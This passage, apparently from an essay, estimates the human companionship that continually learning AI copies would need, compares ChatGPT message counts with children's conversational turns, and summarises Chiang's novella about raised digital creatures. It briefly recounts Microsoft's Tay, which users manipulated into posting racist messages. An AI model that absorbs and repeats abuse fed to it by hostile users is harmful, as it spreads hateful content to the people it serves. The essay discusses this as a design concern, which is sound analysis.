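If the copies keep learning, they may need good company for as long as they run. Nobody knows how much. These are the numbers of full-time workers needed to provide it at three levels:

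| Human contact per copy | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| One hour a week | 26 workers | 26,000 workers |
| 44 minutes a day, as in speech to a small child | 134 workers | 134,000 workers |
| 12 hours a day, as in early childhood | 2,190 workers | 2.19 million workers |

The original caregivers couldn't do this themselves, although every copy would remember being raised by them. Three people each working 40 hours a week could give each of a million copies less than half a second a week.

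Running copies faster than people would also make it harder to give them enough live conversation, because people would still talk at their usual pace. Small children spend about 6% of their waking time listening to speech meant only for them. If live conversation made up the same share of a copy's experience, the copy could average at most about 16 times a person's speed, even on much faster chips.

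### The contact chatbots already get

Customers might supply the continuing contact for free. By mid-2025 people were already sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. TechRound reports that OpenAI confirmed the figure and that more than 330 million of the daily messages came from the United States.

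People probably now send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, which is still the latest count that OpenAI has disclosed, according to a vendor's page, Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users when OpenAI disclosed that count, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026. If these are weekly users who write as often as people did in 2025, they send about 3.6 billion messages a day. They may well write more often, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

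A message and its reply correspond to one conversational turn in LENA's counts. The Denver recordings imply about 640,000 turns in a child's first four years. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 640,000 every 22 seconds.

In 2025 the average weekly chatbot user sent about 3.6 messages a day, while two-year-olds in Denver had 547 turns a day. At 3.6 messages a day, a personal copy that served only one user would need about 490 years to get as many turns as a child has in early childhood. Matching a two-year-old's daily total would take more than 150 such users, most of whom would be strangers to each other.

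#### Why the messages don't add up to an upbringing

The turns in a childhood build on each other. A parent remembers that the child was frightened of the neighbour's dog yesterday and brings it up today. Apart from any notes it saves about a user, ChatGPT learns nothing from the billions of messages it receives in a day. If OpenAI merged the lessons from every conversation at midnight, it would be running Byrnes's parallel scheme on a huge scale, and no conversation could build on what the model had learned from the others that day.

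A company may later train a new model on selected conversations. That model would learn from recordings of people answering its predecessor.

Users also want something different from what a caregiver wants. According to UNU, 56% of work-related messages ask ChatGPT to perform a task. More than 70% of all messages are unrelated to work, but many of those are requests too. About one message in ten involves tutoring, usually with the chatbot as the teacher. In these conversations the chatbot adjusts to the user's needs, as a parent adjusts to a child's. Users sometimes object to an answer or explain why it upset them, and a copy that could learn from these remarks might get something closer to what a child gets. Such remarks are probably a small part of the total.

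Learning from everyone has its own dangers. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that adapted to what people wrote to it on Twitter. Users organised to send it abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages, some of which it was repeating on request. Parents limit who teaches their toddler, and a developer who used customers as caregivers would also have to decide which of them a copy should learn from.

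### A fictional company that sells raised learners

*The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), a novella, follows a company through most of these problems. As fiction, it can't show how a real learner would behave, but it treats the supply of human companionship as a practical business problem, which few technical proposals do.

The company, Blue Gamma, sells "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and begin with almost no knowledge. It first runs them fast, so they live through a few months in about a week and learn to see and move. Then it slows them to human speed, because they need trainers to learn language and social life. Staff in America, England and Australia take turns so training can continue around the clock.

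Two of the digients, Marco and Polo, have the same genome, the program that determines their innate character. They still develop different personalities, because Polo arrives two years later and treats Marco as an older brother. Blue Gamma tells customers to expect such differences when they buy copies.

The digients also learn things that nobody meant to teach. After one owner praises her digient for hugging another that has fallen over, it pushes a third to the ground so that it can hug that one too. When a trainer swears in front of the digients and one of them repeats the word, the company restores them all to their state of three days earlier, which also erases their first time rolling down a hill.

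Restoring an earlier state works less well in a customer's home. One owner restores a disobedient digient twice, and both times it becomes disobedient again. Byrnes's argument implies the same result wherever bad behaviour comes from a learner's drives and surroundings. Ana, a trainer and the story's heroine, warns the owner that she could spend months on a digient that never gets any older.

After several years, a rival company's trainer raises a digient called Andro that will work for anyone, and the company profits by selling hundreds of thousands of copies. Marco is quite happy to be copied too. In a passage quoted in Kara.Reviews' *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, he can't choose between two futures and proposes that one copy of him take each.

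Ana is less relaxed about it. After years of raising a digient called Jax, she concludes that twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to teach, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". A developer could copy the result at almost no cost, but she thinks each copy would still have lived a lifetime and would deserve some respect. Today's language models are a good reason to doubt her first claim, because they learned a great deal of common sense from text in far less time, but this doesn't settle whether a learner can acquire a considerate character that way. If her second claim is right, it would be wrong to erase copies whenever they became inconvenient.

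Blue Gamma fails because too few people are willing to keep its digients company. It has 100,000 customers within a year, but the digients become more demanding as they grow up, and many owners never expected the responsibilities of a parent (Wolfe 2010, *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*). These owners suspend their digients. Volunteers open shelters, but the shelters turn into warehouses, and years later an owners' group has only about twenty members left. Another company tries to solve the problem by requiring its trainers to wear a drug patch that makes them feel affection for their digients.

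Before Blue Gamma closes, Jax tells Ana he wants a job. She has explained that the company pays her to spend time with the other digients, and he wants to earn enough to pay her to play with him more.
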